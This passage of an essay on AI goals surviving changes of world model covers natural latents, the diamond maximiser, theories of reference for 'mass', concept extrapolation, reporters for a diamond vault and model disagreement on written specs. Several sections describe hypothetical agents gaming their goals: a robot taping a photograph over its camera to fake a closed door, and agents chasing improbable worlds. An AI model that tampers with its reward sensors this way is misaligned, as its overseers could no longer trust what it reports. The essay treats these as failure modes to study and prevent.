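Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly because the flips are independent given the bias. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant because the first batch determines it and the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. This error appears twice in the general theorem's bound, so the uncertainty about the majority given the bias is at most about 0.12 bits. It appears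 only once in the inequality above, which lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The two majorities disagree in just under 2% of cases, nearly all of them with coins that are close to fair. The small average error therefore depends on how often Carol meets such coins. If an agent had to choose only among nearly fair coins, the uncertainty could be close to a full bit, and knowing the bias would hardly help.

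### When there is no natural latent

*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* draws the probabilities of $X_1$ and $X_2$ as a grid. An exact natural latent exists if the rows and columns can be ordered so that the possible combinations fall into separate blocks and the two variables are independent within each block. The natural latent is the label of the block. In the guide's example, the blocks are species. Sunflowers are tall and yellow, tulips are short and red, and within a species, knowing a plant's height doesn't help predict its colour.

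A little noise destroys this structure. Suppose two cameras report only whether the door is open, and they disagree 1% of the time, with either one sometimes reporting "open" when the other reports "closed". Every combination of reports is then possible, so $f_1$ and $f_2$ can always agree only if they give the same value for every report. The only exactly redundant variable is therefore a constant. An approximate natural latent survives, since the first camera's report mediates exactly and the second camera's report leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. If the cameras disagree 10% of the time, that uncertainty rises to 0.47 bits, almost half the information in the first camera's report.

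A natural latent can also fail to exist when only some of the observations share information. For example, heat from a sunny roof may affect two upstairs thermometers but not a third one downstairs. A mediator for all three has to include the roof's heat, because it links the upstairs readings, but a redundant variable has to exclude it, because it can't be inferred from the downstairs reading. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation handles such cases by using a separate latent variable for each group of observations, but its guarantee is weaker. Even between two ideal models, one model's variable for a group may be recoverable only by combining the other model's variables for that group and for larger groups.

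Under a looser definition of redundancy, one part need not determine the variable, as long as the other part would add nothing more about it. A comment on Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a mirror that fogs up at about the same temperature at which you get goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature by looking at your skin, although you still don't know it in degrees. Such variables are easier to find in data, because you can look for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. But a rival model might contain only "foggy or clear", so a goal stated in degrees is not guaranteed to remain meaningful in that model.

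In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that a looser natural latent always comes with a strict one, as temperature comes with fogginess here, but one step of the proof was invalid. A year later Lorell, with the help of language models, produced a computer-checked proof for two observations. It shows that the best strict latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the looser one. Others have since reduced the factor to 96 and shown that it can't be below about 1.9. Even with a factor of 96, a looser latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that some strict latent has a total error of at most about 1 bit. That bound is useless for a yes-or-no variable, which carries at most 1 bit of information.

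### Agreeing on the predictions and the parts

The theorem requires the two models to make the same predictions only about the two chosen parts. Agents usually change their models to predict better, and the theorem can still apply if the predictions that change are about other things. For example, a new theory of matter may make new predictions about distant stars and still predict the same thermometer readings.

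Small disagreements between the models can matter, though. Suppose the old model assigns probability 1 to two disks holding copies of the same file of 100,000 random bits, while the new model assigns probability 0.001 to the second disk holding an unrelated file. The two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. But if the new model uses the second disk's contents as its latent variable, that variable leaves about 100 bits of uncertainty about the first disk. The translation is still right 999 times out of 1,000, so the size of the error is partly an artefact of measuring it in bits. Whether the remaining case matters depends on the utilities, which the theorem doesn't cover.

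Both models must also divide the observations in the same way. If we put both cameras' views of the door into one part and the two lamps into the other, the parts have nothing in common. Only constants are then redundant, so the door is no longer guaranteed to reappear, even though the house and the predictions are the same. In de Blanc's method, the agent's actions and sensors are the fixed points for comparing models. Here, the division into parts partly serves that purpose.

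An agent's own actions can also break the redundancy. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* stresses that a latent is natural only relative to a dataset, since somebody could paint all the tulips blue. An agent with a temperature goal could similarly heat only the air around one thermometer. The thermometers would then disagree, and the old rule's answer would depend on which one the agent used. A designer would therefore want the redundancy to hold under the plans the agent might consider, which is a much stronger condition than holding in past data.

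### Do people value natural latents?

Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, a wide variety of minds will learn the same high-level concepts from the same environment. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect this of natural latents. First, every mediator determines the natural latent, so the latent is the most compact way to pass information from one part to the other, which makes it useful to a predictor with limited capacity. Second, the latent is the most informative variable that survives the loss of either part, which makes it useful to a system that must handle missing inputs.

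Neither reason has been proved to hold for trained networks, and the empirical support is indirect. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that engineers can successfully merge separate neural networks. These observations, along with more contested evidence that networks converge, suggest shared concepts, but they don't show that the concepts satisfy mediation and redundancy. In their paper, Wentworth and Lorell don't measure either condition in a trained network.

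Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is much less optimistic. According to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he mostly expects AIs to use concepts alien to ours, at least where it matters. In his own account, Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but he expects larger differences in concepts about action, and the largest in concepts that involve a mind's own workings. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand" because it has nothing like effort. Wentworth agrees that an AI wouldn't use that concept internally as people do, but thinks "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural variable for predicting humans. That would be enough for a goal, which only requires the variable to be somewhere in the AI's model.

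The two are closer than they first appear, since both expect agreement about much of the physical world. Wentworth once put the probability that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions at 85% or more. He was less sure that the concept of "human values" is one. Wentworth and Lorell's worked examples are also mostly physical, such as gases, dice and coins, and it is hard to say what the two parts would be for loyalty or fairness. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* suggests that the Victorian concept of politeness is less natural than the difference between tulips and sunflowers, because it depends so much on culture.

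Another worry is that there are too many natural candidates for "human values". *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some are more natural than others, and that AI systems will tend to use the most natural ones. However, it tentatively suggests that the most natural candidate is something like a minimal summary of the values we would want an AI to pursue, rather than those values themselves. The theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it gives at most one natural latent for each division of the observations, and there are many ways to choose and divide observations of human behaviour.

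The examples in *The Pointers Problem* are harder still. A happy smile and a forced one can look the same in every photograph. If so, happiness isn't redundant across photographs, and a model could predict them all perfectly without a variable for it. Happiness might become roughly redundant if the observations included more of the world, such as the missing friend's diary and the neighbours' memories, since each may reveal whether the friend is happy. But the guarantee would then require the person's model and the AI's to make the same predictions about the diary, which the person and the AI might never read.

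## What if a term in the goal splits in two or refers to nothing?

A natural latent has to reappear in any model that explains the same observations, but most goals refer to things without that guarantee. A new model may split one of these things in two, or contain nothing that fits the old description. The standard example in AI safety is an agent whose goal is to make diamonds.

### The diamond maximiser

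The diamond maximiser is an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks unusually easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the designers of an agent meant to make diamonds know about atoms but not nuclei. They let the agent consider only hypotheses in which the universe consists of indivisible atoms, because nobody knows how to count the diamonds in an arbitrary computer program that predicts the agent's sensor readings. Each atom is an entry with a type number and a list of the atoms bound to it. Carbon is type 6, and the utility function counts the type-6 entries whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 entries.

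Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow that. The simplest hypothesis that still fits is a universe of basic atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the output to the agent's camera. Pärnpuu attributes this prediction to Yudkowsky. The agent would treat the world it sees as an illusion and try to increase the amount of diamond outside the computer.

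Allowing more hypotheses doesn't help if the utility function stays the same. Suppose the agent now gives universes of basic atoms a probability of only one in a billion. In all the others, the utility function finds no type-6 entries and returns zero, so the expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a) = 10^{-9}\cdot \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, \text{basic atoms}] + (1 - 10^{-9})\cdot 0$$

Only the first term depends on the action, and its tiny positive factor doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. The agent would therefore pass up turning a mountain into real diamond if another action was expected to yield one more diamond in the improbable universes.

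Most people would want the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and some electrons around it, that a covalent bond is a sharing of electrons, and that it should count those instead. In this step, called utility rebinding, the agent has to find whatever plays the role of the old terms in the new model and rewrite its utility function in terms of that. It may have to do this without help, since its designers may not know about protons.

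### Carbon-14

Rebinding can raise questions that are not purely factual. For example, an agent that discovers isotopes has to decide whether to count carbon-14 as carbon. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds, so it can form a diamond, but it is heavier and radioactive, and about half of it turns into nitrogen every 5,730 years.

The easy default is to let both isotopes inherit the value of "carbon", as the locked and unlocked doors inherited the value of "closed", but this doesn't settle whether "as much diamond as possible" means the most atoms or the most mass. The two measures gave the same ranking while the designers thought that all carbon atoms weighed the same. With isotopes, the rankings can differ. A diamond made of 1,100 carbon-12 atoms has more atoms than one made of 1,000 carbon-14 atoms, but it is lighter (13,200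 atomic mass units against 14,000). Nothing in the original goal favours either measure.

A designer can also settle such a question by accident. Suppose they anticipate new physics and tell the agent to look for clusters of six things of one kind, six of another and six of a third, with each cluster bound to four similar ones. That describes the electrons, protons and neutrons of carbon-12 quite well, but it excludes carbon-14, even though nobody decided that carbon-14 is worthless.

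The same thing can happen with goals that matter more. Pärnpuu imagines an agent that looks after people's health and defines a human being biologically. He asks what it would do with patients who have replaced much of their bodies with technology. If we redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition will determine whether a chimpanzee is a person, perhaps before anyone has thought about how much chimpanzees should count. Rebinding can therefore require a new value judgement. More knowledge of physics or biology may inform that judgement but doesn't supply it.

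### Two things called mass

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem in the history of physics. In Newton's mechanics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same for all observers. In relativity, no quantity has both properties. Rest mass $m_0$ is the same for everyone, but multiplying it by velocity gives too little momentum. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum, but it depends on the body's speed $v$ relative to the observer:

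$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. So what did Newton's followers refer to when they said "mass"?

Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that the Newtonian term "mass" partially referred to both relativistic mass and rest mass, without determinately referring to either, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this account, a sentence about mass is determinately true if it is true on both readings and determinately false if it is false on both. Otherwise it is neither. For example, "The brick on this table has more mass than the feather beside it" is determinately true because it is true on both readings.

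This has the same form as the meaningfulness criterion, with readings in place of scales. If $R$ is the set of readings, a sentence $S$ has a determinate truth value when

$$S \text{ is true on } r \iff S \text{ is true on } r' \qquad \text{for all } r, r' \in R$$

A kind of statement passes the measurement theorists' test only if it is safe for all possible measurements, whereas Field's rule applies to a single sentence about a single situation. A goal can therefore fail the test and still be determinate for nearly all the options an agent meets.

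A stricter theory of reference would lose those answers. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, follows Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis in treating a theoretical term as shorthand for a description. "Atom", for example, might mean "the thing that is the smallest part of matter separable by chemical means, comes in a different species for each element, and combines in simple whole-number ratios". The term refers only if exactly one thing fits the description. If several things fit, every claim that uses the term is false, except the claim that no such thing exists. If both quantities fit the description behind "mass", even the claim about the brick and the feather is false. A goal that mentions mass would then give no guidance, whereas Field's rule keeps every comparison on which the readings agree.

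Papineau's main point is that usually nobody can say exactly which beliefs about a thing belong to its definition, and usually it doesn't matter. Some beliefs definitely belong, and others perhaps do. If the definite ones already single out one thing, and that thing also fits the doubtful ones, then the term refers to it whichever doubtful beliefs we include. The choice matters only when different choices pick out different things, several things, or nothing. Carbon became such a case if "all carbon atoms weigh the same" was one of the doubtful beliefs. Papineau's remedy is to tighten the definition, which for a goal means making the value judgement.

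### Choosing the box with less mass

Suppose a robot has the goal "choose the box with less mass". Box A has a rest mass of 1.00 kg and stands still in the laboratory. Box B has a rest mass of 0.90 kg and flies past at 0.6 times the speed of light, which makes its relativistic mass $0.90/\sqrt{1 - 0.36} = 1.125$ kg.

| Reading of "mass" | Box A | Box B | Box with less mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest mass | 1.00 kg | 0.90 kg | B |
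| Relativistic mass, measured in the laboratory | 1.00 kg | 1.125 kg | A |
| Relativistic mass, measured by someone riding on B | 1.25 kg | 0.90 kg | B |

The two readings give different answers in the laboratory, so the goal doesn't determine a choice. But they give the same answer whenever box B travels at less than about 0.44 times the speed of light. At the speed of an airliner, they could give different answers only for boxes whose rest masses differ by less than one part in a trillion, so a designer could test this robot for years without discovering that its goal is ambiguous.

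The last row adds a complication. Relativistic mass depends on who measures it, so "less relativistic mass" isn't a complete instruction either. It needs a named observer, as "weighed 150" needed a named unit. This seems a good reason to prefer rest mass, but it isn't decisive. If the designer wanted the box that contains less material, rest mass is the better reading. If they wanted the box that would do less damage to a laboratory wall, the relativistic reading does better, because it takes the box's motion into account. (Neither reading measures damage exactly.)

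Some philosophers deny that such terms split. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend went further than Field and held that Newton's "mass" and Einstein's refer to different things. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, argues that the word kept its referent, because no other possible referent is close enough to fit. If a bag of five-gram coins weighs 51 grams, we conclude that it holds ten coins, not 10.2, because there are no fractional coins. Similarly, both theories assign the moon the same mass, up to tiny errors, so both refer to the same property of the moon. If possible referents were packed closely together, any small change of theory could move a term to a new one. Norton associates widely spaced ("sparse") referents with realism about science and closely packed ("dense") ones with antirealism, and expects no agreement between the two camps.

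Norton's argument covers only low speeds, where both theories apply, so it doesn't help the robot with box B. But it does suggest that a goal is safer in a new model if it refers to coins or planets rather than to a position on a continuum. By this standard, a direction in a neural network is a poor choice of referent, because other directions are always arbitrarily close to it.

### Keeping the value

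Yudkowsky proposes that an agent keep valuing whatever the old thing turns out to be. If X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y should inherit X's place in the utility function. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives the example of people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is disordered kinetic energy. Under this default, they will still prefer warm summers to cold winters. They could instead conclude that there is no heat, only moving particles, and that nothing they cared about exists. But people don't conclude that socks don't exist when they learn that socks consist of threads, and Arbital argues that the conclusion about heat contains a value judgement, namely that heat is only worth having if it is basic to physics.

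The best argument for this default is that we had no reason to expect the lowest level of physics to match our inborn concepts. An agent that insists on a match will end up valuing nothing. But Arbital concedes that consistency doesn't force anyone to accept the default. Someone who has completely stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as someone who now cares about kinetic energy. The argument can only appeal to people who are still undecided.

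The more serious objection is that when a term splits, the default doesn't determine which Y should inherit the value. Arbital gives the example of people who had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. They may let both kinds inherit the value, or decide that they never cared about chillies in that way. The original example also has complications. Norton points out that temperature is mean kinetic energy only in special cases, and that heat radiation has a temperature this definition doesn't cover. Someone who rebinds "warmth" to moving particles has to decide separately whether a glowing, airless oven is warm inside.

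Arbital also considers people who had come to believe that heat is a fluid called caloric and that this fluid is what makes warmth good. Looking for the thing most like caloric, perhaps electricity, would be a strange way to rescue their values. It would be better to go back to the feeling that came before the theory and attach that to kinetic energy. A person can do this, but the diamond maximiser can't, because it has only a rule for counting type-6 entries. Anything that came before the rule was in its designers' minds. (In a comment on the page, a reader objects that felt heat was the fixed point all along and that kinetic energy is only a model of it, which would tie the goal to experience and not to physics.)

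### Collecting the possible readings

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, treats new physics as an extreme case of a common problem in trained systems. According to Pärnpuu, Armstrong suggested in 2016 that an agent that behaves well in training but badly in a more general environment is going through an ontological crisis, because regularities it relied on have disappeared. Armstrong later called the general problem model splintering. Features that always occurred together in the old model can occur separately in the new one, which makes a goal defined by them ambiguous. His remedy, concept extrapolation, is to identify the different goals that fit the old data, notice where they conflict, and extend the concept as its designers would want.

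Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built an image test for this. The labelled pictures show smiling faces with the word "happy" printed on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad", so a classifier could be responding to either the face or the word. Some unlabelled pictures pair a face with the opposite word, and the task is to produce one classifier for the face and another for the word. In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues applied concept extrapolation to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level. Ordinary agents often learn to run to the right and ignore the coin when it is somewhere else. Armstrong's team reported that their agent could go for the coin in such levels without any new information about rewards.

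This approach is attractive because researchers can test it now, without waiting for an agent to discover new physics. But in both experiments the researchers knew the two readings in advance, and in CoinRun they also knew which one was right. An agent that weighed carbon atoms would find data that separate the isotopes, just as the mixed pictures separate faces from words, but it could not tell from those data whether its designers want carbon-14.

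A more cautious agent could avoid the choice by acting only on comparisons that hold on every reading. It would count option $a$ as at least as good as option $b$ when

$$EU_r(a) \ge EU_r(b) \quad \text{for every } r \in R$$

This is Field's rule applied to preferences. It is appealing because the agent never acts on a comparison that the designer would reject, whichever reading the designer had in mind. Suppose a third box, C, is at rest and has a rest mass of 1.2 kg. Measured in the laboratory, C has more mass than A or B on both readings, so the agent can rule out C but still can't choose between A and B.

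The rule depends heavily on the list of readings. Newton called mass the "quantity of matter", so someone might add the number of atoms as a third reading. If A and B are iron and C is lead, C contains the fewest atoms, and the agent can no longer rule out any of the boxes. Each extra reading can only remove comparisons, so a designer who tries to be thorough may end up with an agent that never acts. Doing nothing isn't always safe, for instance if the robot has to move one of the boxes out of someone's way. Averaging the readings would always produce a ranking, but someone would first have to decide how much each reading counts.

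### Asking the programmers

If rebinding requires a value judgement, the obvious approach is for the agent to ask the people whose values are at stake. The agent can wait until two readings of the goal lead to different plans, then explain the difference and ask. This would probably work well for carbon-14, because a chemist could explain isotopes to the designers in a few minutes, and they could then say which kind of diamond they want.

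Asking the programmers is difficult because "programmer" is also a term in the agent's model. If the agent defines programmers as objects made of basic carbon atoms, it will be unable to identify them once its model no longer treats carbon atoms as basic, which is when it needs to ask. Defining them as the causes of its own code may be more robust, but that definition must also work in the new model.

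A second difficulty for the agent is recognising that there is something to ask. Suppose a surgical robot's plan would turn a sick dog into its exact mirror image. The dog's organs would be healthy, but it would starve because its mirrored body chemistry couldn't use ordinary food. If the robot asked whether the owner wanted a healthy dog, an owner who had never heard of this problem would say yes. Moving the dog or turning it around is harmless, and nobody would mind a mirror-imaged diamond. The robot must already know a good deal about what people want from dogs to know that it should ask about mirroring one.

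### Treating the goal as void

Some terms have no good candidates. Papineau gives the example of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. The term has no referent, even though something real, such as air without oxygen, was present when chemists used the word. Pärnpuu calls goals built on such terms "warrantless". His examples include an agent that has to find someone's sister when there is no sister, and a medieval agent that has to reduce disease by getting rid of witches.

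If the designers of the second agent recorded that the purpose was less disease, it can drop the witches and turn to bacteria. If they stored only "as few witches as possible", the goal can still cause harm. The number of witches is almost certainly zero whatever the agent does, so, like the diamond maximiser, it will act for the unlikely worlds in which some of its neighbours are witches. To treat a goal as void, the agent therefore needs a separate instruction to stop pursuing it, not just a utility function that returns zero.

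The argument for stopping is that it alerts the agent's designers to the problem, and an obvious failure is less dangerous than a subtle one. In a 2011 classification that Pärnpuu reproduces, Armstrong rated the danger as low when an ontological crisis scrambles the agent's utility completely and the agent can't influence the result. He rated it highest when the crisis adds a lot of noise to the utility function, because people would find the change hard to detect.

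Almost every scientific concept has turned out to be partly wrong. "Atom" originally meant something indivisible, so an agent that abandoned a goal as soon as one of its assumptions proved false would have abandoned its goals about atoms when physicists split one. The agent therefore needs a rule for how much of the old description must remain true, and Papineau argued that ordinary usage doesn't supply one. Abandoning the goal seems right if it is about witches and wrong if it is about carbon, but many cases are less clear.

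### Is there a true boundary to find?

All these responses would be easier if there were a fact about which things count as diamond in every situation, and a machine could discover it. Automated ontology identification attempts roughly this. Suppose an AI predicts what the cameras in a vault will record, and people have answered "is the diamond in the vault?" for a set of easy cases. The task is to find a second program, called a reporter, that reads the AI's internal computations and answers the same question in cases that people can't judge. The reporter must never answer yes when the true answer is no, and it must correctly answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

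These requirements seem modest, but they lead to a surprising conclusion. Since the reporter's yes answers are always right, we can add its new cases to the easy set, train on the larger set, and find another reporter that goes a little further. Combining the reporters is safe because none of them ever wrongly says yes. If this step is possible for every set short of the full one, the process has no stopping point until it covers all the cases. (It might still never get there, since the steps could become smaller and smaller.)

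Critics doubt this because the reporters would have to handle cases like the mirror-imaged dog, where the right extension of a concept depends on what people value. They don't see how training data containing only answers to factual questions could provide that information about values. They conclude, without a formal proof, that no method can meet both requirements using a limited set of easy cases.

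One reply is that the puzzle comes from assuming a true answer for every case, which presupposes that something settles how the concept extends. Without that assumption, the reporter could answer "ambiguous" when someone grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust in the vault. An agent could then choose plans that keep the diamond clearly safe, without anyone having to classify the dust. Critics answer that the reporter would still need a boundary between clear and ambiguous cases, and that this boundary also depends on people's values. Supporters think that a fairly large set of cases is uncontroversial, including at least everything that follows logically from the labelled examples.

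The reply seems right that an agent rarely needs a complete boundary, and Field's account shows how a term can have clear cases without one. But the critics' point also applies to Field's account, since someone has to decide which readings to include, and the quantity-of-matter example shows how much can depend on that choice.

*Science-informed normativity* treats the dispute as a matter of degree, asking whether people's values converge or diverge when they restate them in a better ontology. Suppose an egoist starts to believe that personal identity comes in degrees. A reasonable egoist would then come to care about people who are partly the same person as them, and so move closer to someone who cares about everyone's pleasure. But two people who both refuse to coerce others may diverge once they see the mind as a collection of competing parts, because one may decide that forcing oneself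 to work is also coercion while the other does not.

How far values converge depends on which restatements count as reasonable. An agent could always pretend to have the old ontology and carry on as before, which is more or less what the first diamond maximiser does. According to the essay, most people would probably reject this as irrational, just as they would think it irrational to keep valuing people's souls after deciding that "soul" is not a meaningful concept. This standard rules out some ways of extending a goal, but it still allows both ways of counting carbon-14.

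## Can a goal be fixed by something outside the model?

The methods so far look for the goal's terms inside the new model. Metrologists had a similar problem with the unit of mass. A balance can measure ratios of weights but can't set the unit, so from 1889 to 2019 they defined the kilogram as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder in a vault near Paris. Naming a single object fixed the unit, much as the bell distinguished the rooms in the ring.

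A goal anchored to something outside the model can go wrong in much the same ways as a kilogram defined by a metal cylinder. The cylinder was also about 39 millimetres tall, and nothing in the metal shows that it was a standard of mass and not of height. Over a century, its mass and those of its official copies drifted apart by about 50 micrograms. Because the cylinder still weighed exactly one kilogram by definition, the copies counted as having become heavier. And someone who had to produce a two-kilogram block could in principle have filed away half the cylinder, which would have made a one-kilogram block weigh two kilograms by definition.

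### Rewards on an input channel

An agent can change its whole theory of the world and still receive the same kinds of signals from its sensors. These signals are its percepts. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has a goal defined entirely on percepts. One of its input channels carries a number, the reward, and AIXI chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

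$$V(\pi) = \sum_q w_q\, \mathbb{E}_q[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m \mid \pi]$$

Here $q$ ranges over all computer programs that reproduce what AIXI has observed so far, and the weight $w_q$ is larger for shorter programs. One program may simulate atoms and another quantum fields. AIXI does not need to locate its goal in either simulation, because every program has to predict the reward and the formula uses nothing else.

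A percept goal would be equally easy to carry over in the corridor that turned out to have five places. If $r(s)$ is the value of sensor symbol $s$, the new utilities are

$$U'(j) = \sum_s r(s)\,P(s \mid j)$$

where $P(s \mid j)$ is the probability of that symbol at new place $j$. If the reading "right end" is worth 1 and the others 0, then place 5 gets 1 and the rest get 0, without any search for a translation map. Such a goal even passes the stricter bisimulation test, because states with the same predictions get the same value.

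De Blanc rejects this solution because the reward is only a proxy, and the agent may be able to manipulate whatever produces it. Suppose the household robot gets a reward of 1 if its hall camera shows a closed door an hour from now. On a windy day, a door that it closes stays closed with probability 0.95, while a photograph of a closed door taped over the lens works with probability 0.99, so the robot will use the photograph. A new model of the house doesn't correct this, because the goal was always about the picture, and a better model may reveal more ways to fake the picture.

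A goal defined by percepts also keeps its meaning only as long as the sensors stay the same. If an engineer replaces the camera with a laser scanner, the robot receives no more pictures, so the goal "see a picture of a closed door" becomes meaningless and the robot has an ontological crisis after all. A reward channel is more robust because it can carry a number from any device. But someone then has to decide which scans to reward, which requires a concept of a closed door that doesn't depend on the camera. Running both sensors together for a while would provide matched pictures and scans, but these examples would be wrong if a photograph was covering the lens at the time.

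### Whatever caused these pictures

A goal might refer to the thing that affects an agent's sensors rather than to the sensor readings, and philosophers have a theory of how words do this. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that many terms are not shorthand for a description. On their view, "water" already referred to H₂O in 1750, when people knew nothing about hydrogen, because it referred to whatever the stuff in lakes and rivers was. Later speakers inherit the reference from earlier ones, so a community can replace its whole theory of water and still talk about the same thing.

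A designer could give an agent a goal of this form by storing some pictures of closed doors and telling the agent to bring about whatever caused them. The agent would then need a model in which it can look for causes. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and nobody knows how to find a door in one. A causal model is more useful because it lists variables and specifies which of them directly affect which others.

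Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* describes a similar two-step process, in which the agent infers a model of its environment from its past observations and actions, then calculates utility from that model. Hibbard was responding partly to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had argued that a reward-seeking agent would use a "delusion box", a device that lets it choose its own observations. With Hibbard's kind of utility function, the robot would gain nothing by taping up the photograph. Its model includes both the photograph and the door and predicts that the door would stay open, so this action scores 0, while closing the door scores 0.95.

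The difficulty is that the designer has to describe how to recognise a door in a model that the agent hasn't learned yet. Hibbard accepts that such descriptions are assumptions about the environment, and that the method therefore won't work in every environment. A stored picture needs less description, but many things helped to cause it.

### Which cause?

| Link in the causal chain | A plan that produces it |
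|---|---|
| The signal in the camera's cable | Feed a recording into the cable |
| The light entering the lens | Tape a photograph over the lens |
| The visible front of the door | Put up a painted panel |
| The door being closed | Close the door |
| The person who closed it | Bring that person back |

All five links were present whenever the designer took a picture, so the pictures alone can't show which one the designer meant. A second camera elsewhere in the hall narrows the choice. It has its own cable, lens and view of the door, so the nearest cause that both sets of pictures share is the door itself. This resembles the redundancy condition for natural latents. The person who closed the door is also a shared cause, so the goal has to specify the nearest one. The designer can also add contrasting examples, such as a picture of a painted panel labeled "not closed", but each example rules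 out only a mistake that somebody anticipated.

The tense of the instruction matters too. If the robot has to bring about "whatever causes pictures like these", it can hang a screen in front of both cameras, and the screen becomes the nearest shared cause. "Whatever caused these pictures" doesn't allow this, because nothing the robot does later can change what caused the stored pictures. Kripke made a similar point about the standard bar that once defined the metre. The bar's length at one moment can fix which length "one metre" refers to, so the metre stays the same even if the bar later shrinks. If "kilogram" worked like this, filing down the cylinder would not change how many kilograms anything else weighs.

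Even when the cause is clear, the agent has to decide which other things count as the same kind. One particular oak door caused the pictures, but the kind could be oak doors, doors in general or barriers. For water, Putnam could leave this question to science, because chemists found one structure in nearly all the samples. Jade, however, turned out to be two different minerals. For doors, it is hard to see how any scientific discovery could settle whether a bead curtain counts as one.

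According to another group of theories, a symbol is about whatever evolution, training or a designer shaped it to reflect accurately. This explains how a symbol can be wrong. If the designers kept adjusting the robot's door signal until it matched the door, the signal is about the door, and it is wrong when a photograph sets it off. Later changes to the model don't affect what the symbol is about, because they don't alter its history.

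The history may not settle the question either. The signal that makes a frog shoot out its tongue helped the frog's ancestors because small dark moving things were usually flies, and flies were food. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether the signal is about small dark moving things, flies, or food. Similarly, if the robot's designers only compared the door signal with ordinary camera pictures, their adjustments fitted it equally well to the pictures and to the door. To decide between the two, we have to ask what the designers wanted, which is what the goal was supposed to record.

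### Giving every model the same sentence

Designers can also write down what they want. The sentence "Keep the front door closed" doesn't mention any coordinates in a model's internal representation, and a developer can give it to each new model unchanged. Its meaning depends on how people generally use the words, not on any one speaker. Putnam pointed out that people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because they rely on others who can.

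The text itself stays the same whichever model reads it, so the test has to apply to what models do with it. Write $J_m(s, c)$ for the verdict of model $m$ on whether situation $s$ violates rule $c$. The rule keeps its meaning to the extent that

$$J_m(s, c) = J_{m'}(s, c)$$

for different models $m$ and $m'$.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured how consistently models apply OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. They gave the whole document to three models from different companies and had each judge 5,000 responses as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Pairs of models agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the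 text. For example, one response outlined a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 found no falsehoods in it, while Claude 4 Sonnet concluded that leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues generated their scenarios to force a choice between two values, which probably lowered agreement. But models also disagree about how to apply vague rules to ordinary conversations. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and had five open models apply them to 1,000 real conversations. For 20 of the rules, the five models reached different verdicts on more than half of the conversations. For the rule "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit",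 they did so on more than 85%. Telling the models how to interpret the five most disputed rules, for example narrowly or broadly, generally reduced the disagreement.

Agreement can also be much higher. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for models that use software tools, three judges from different companies used the same rubric to sort responses into four classes. All three agreed on 553 of 607 cases, with a kappa of 0.78.

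In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had six models read short principles and say which of two chatbot responses each principle favoured. When two models both thought that a principle applied, they chose the same response 72% to 73% of the time. A single model that repeated the task made the same choice 80.5% of the time. Clifford and colleagues conclude that what a principle means in practice depends on the model. That seems right, but changing the model adds only about 8 percentage points to the almost 20% disagreement found when one model repeats the task. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain if the developer never replaced the model.

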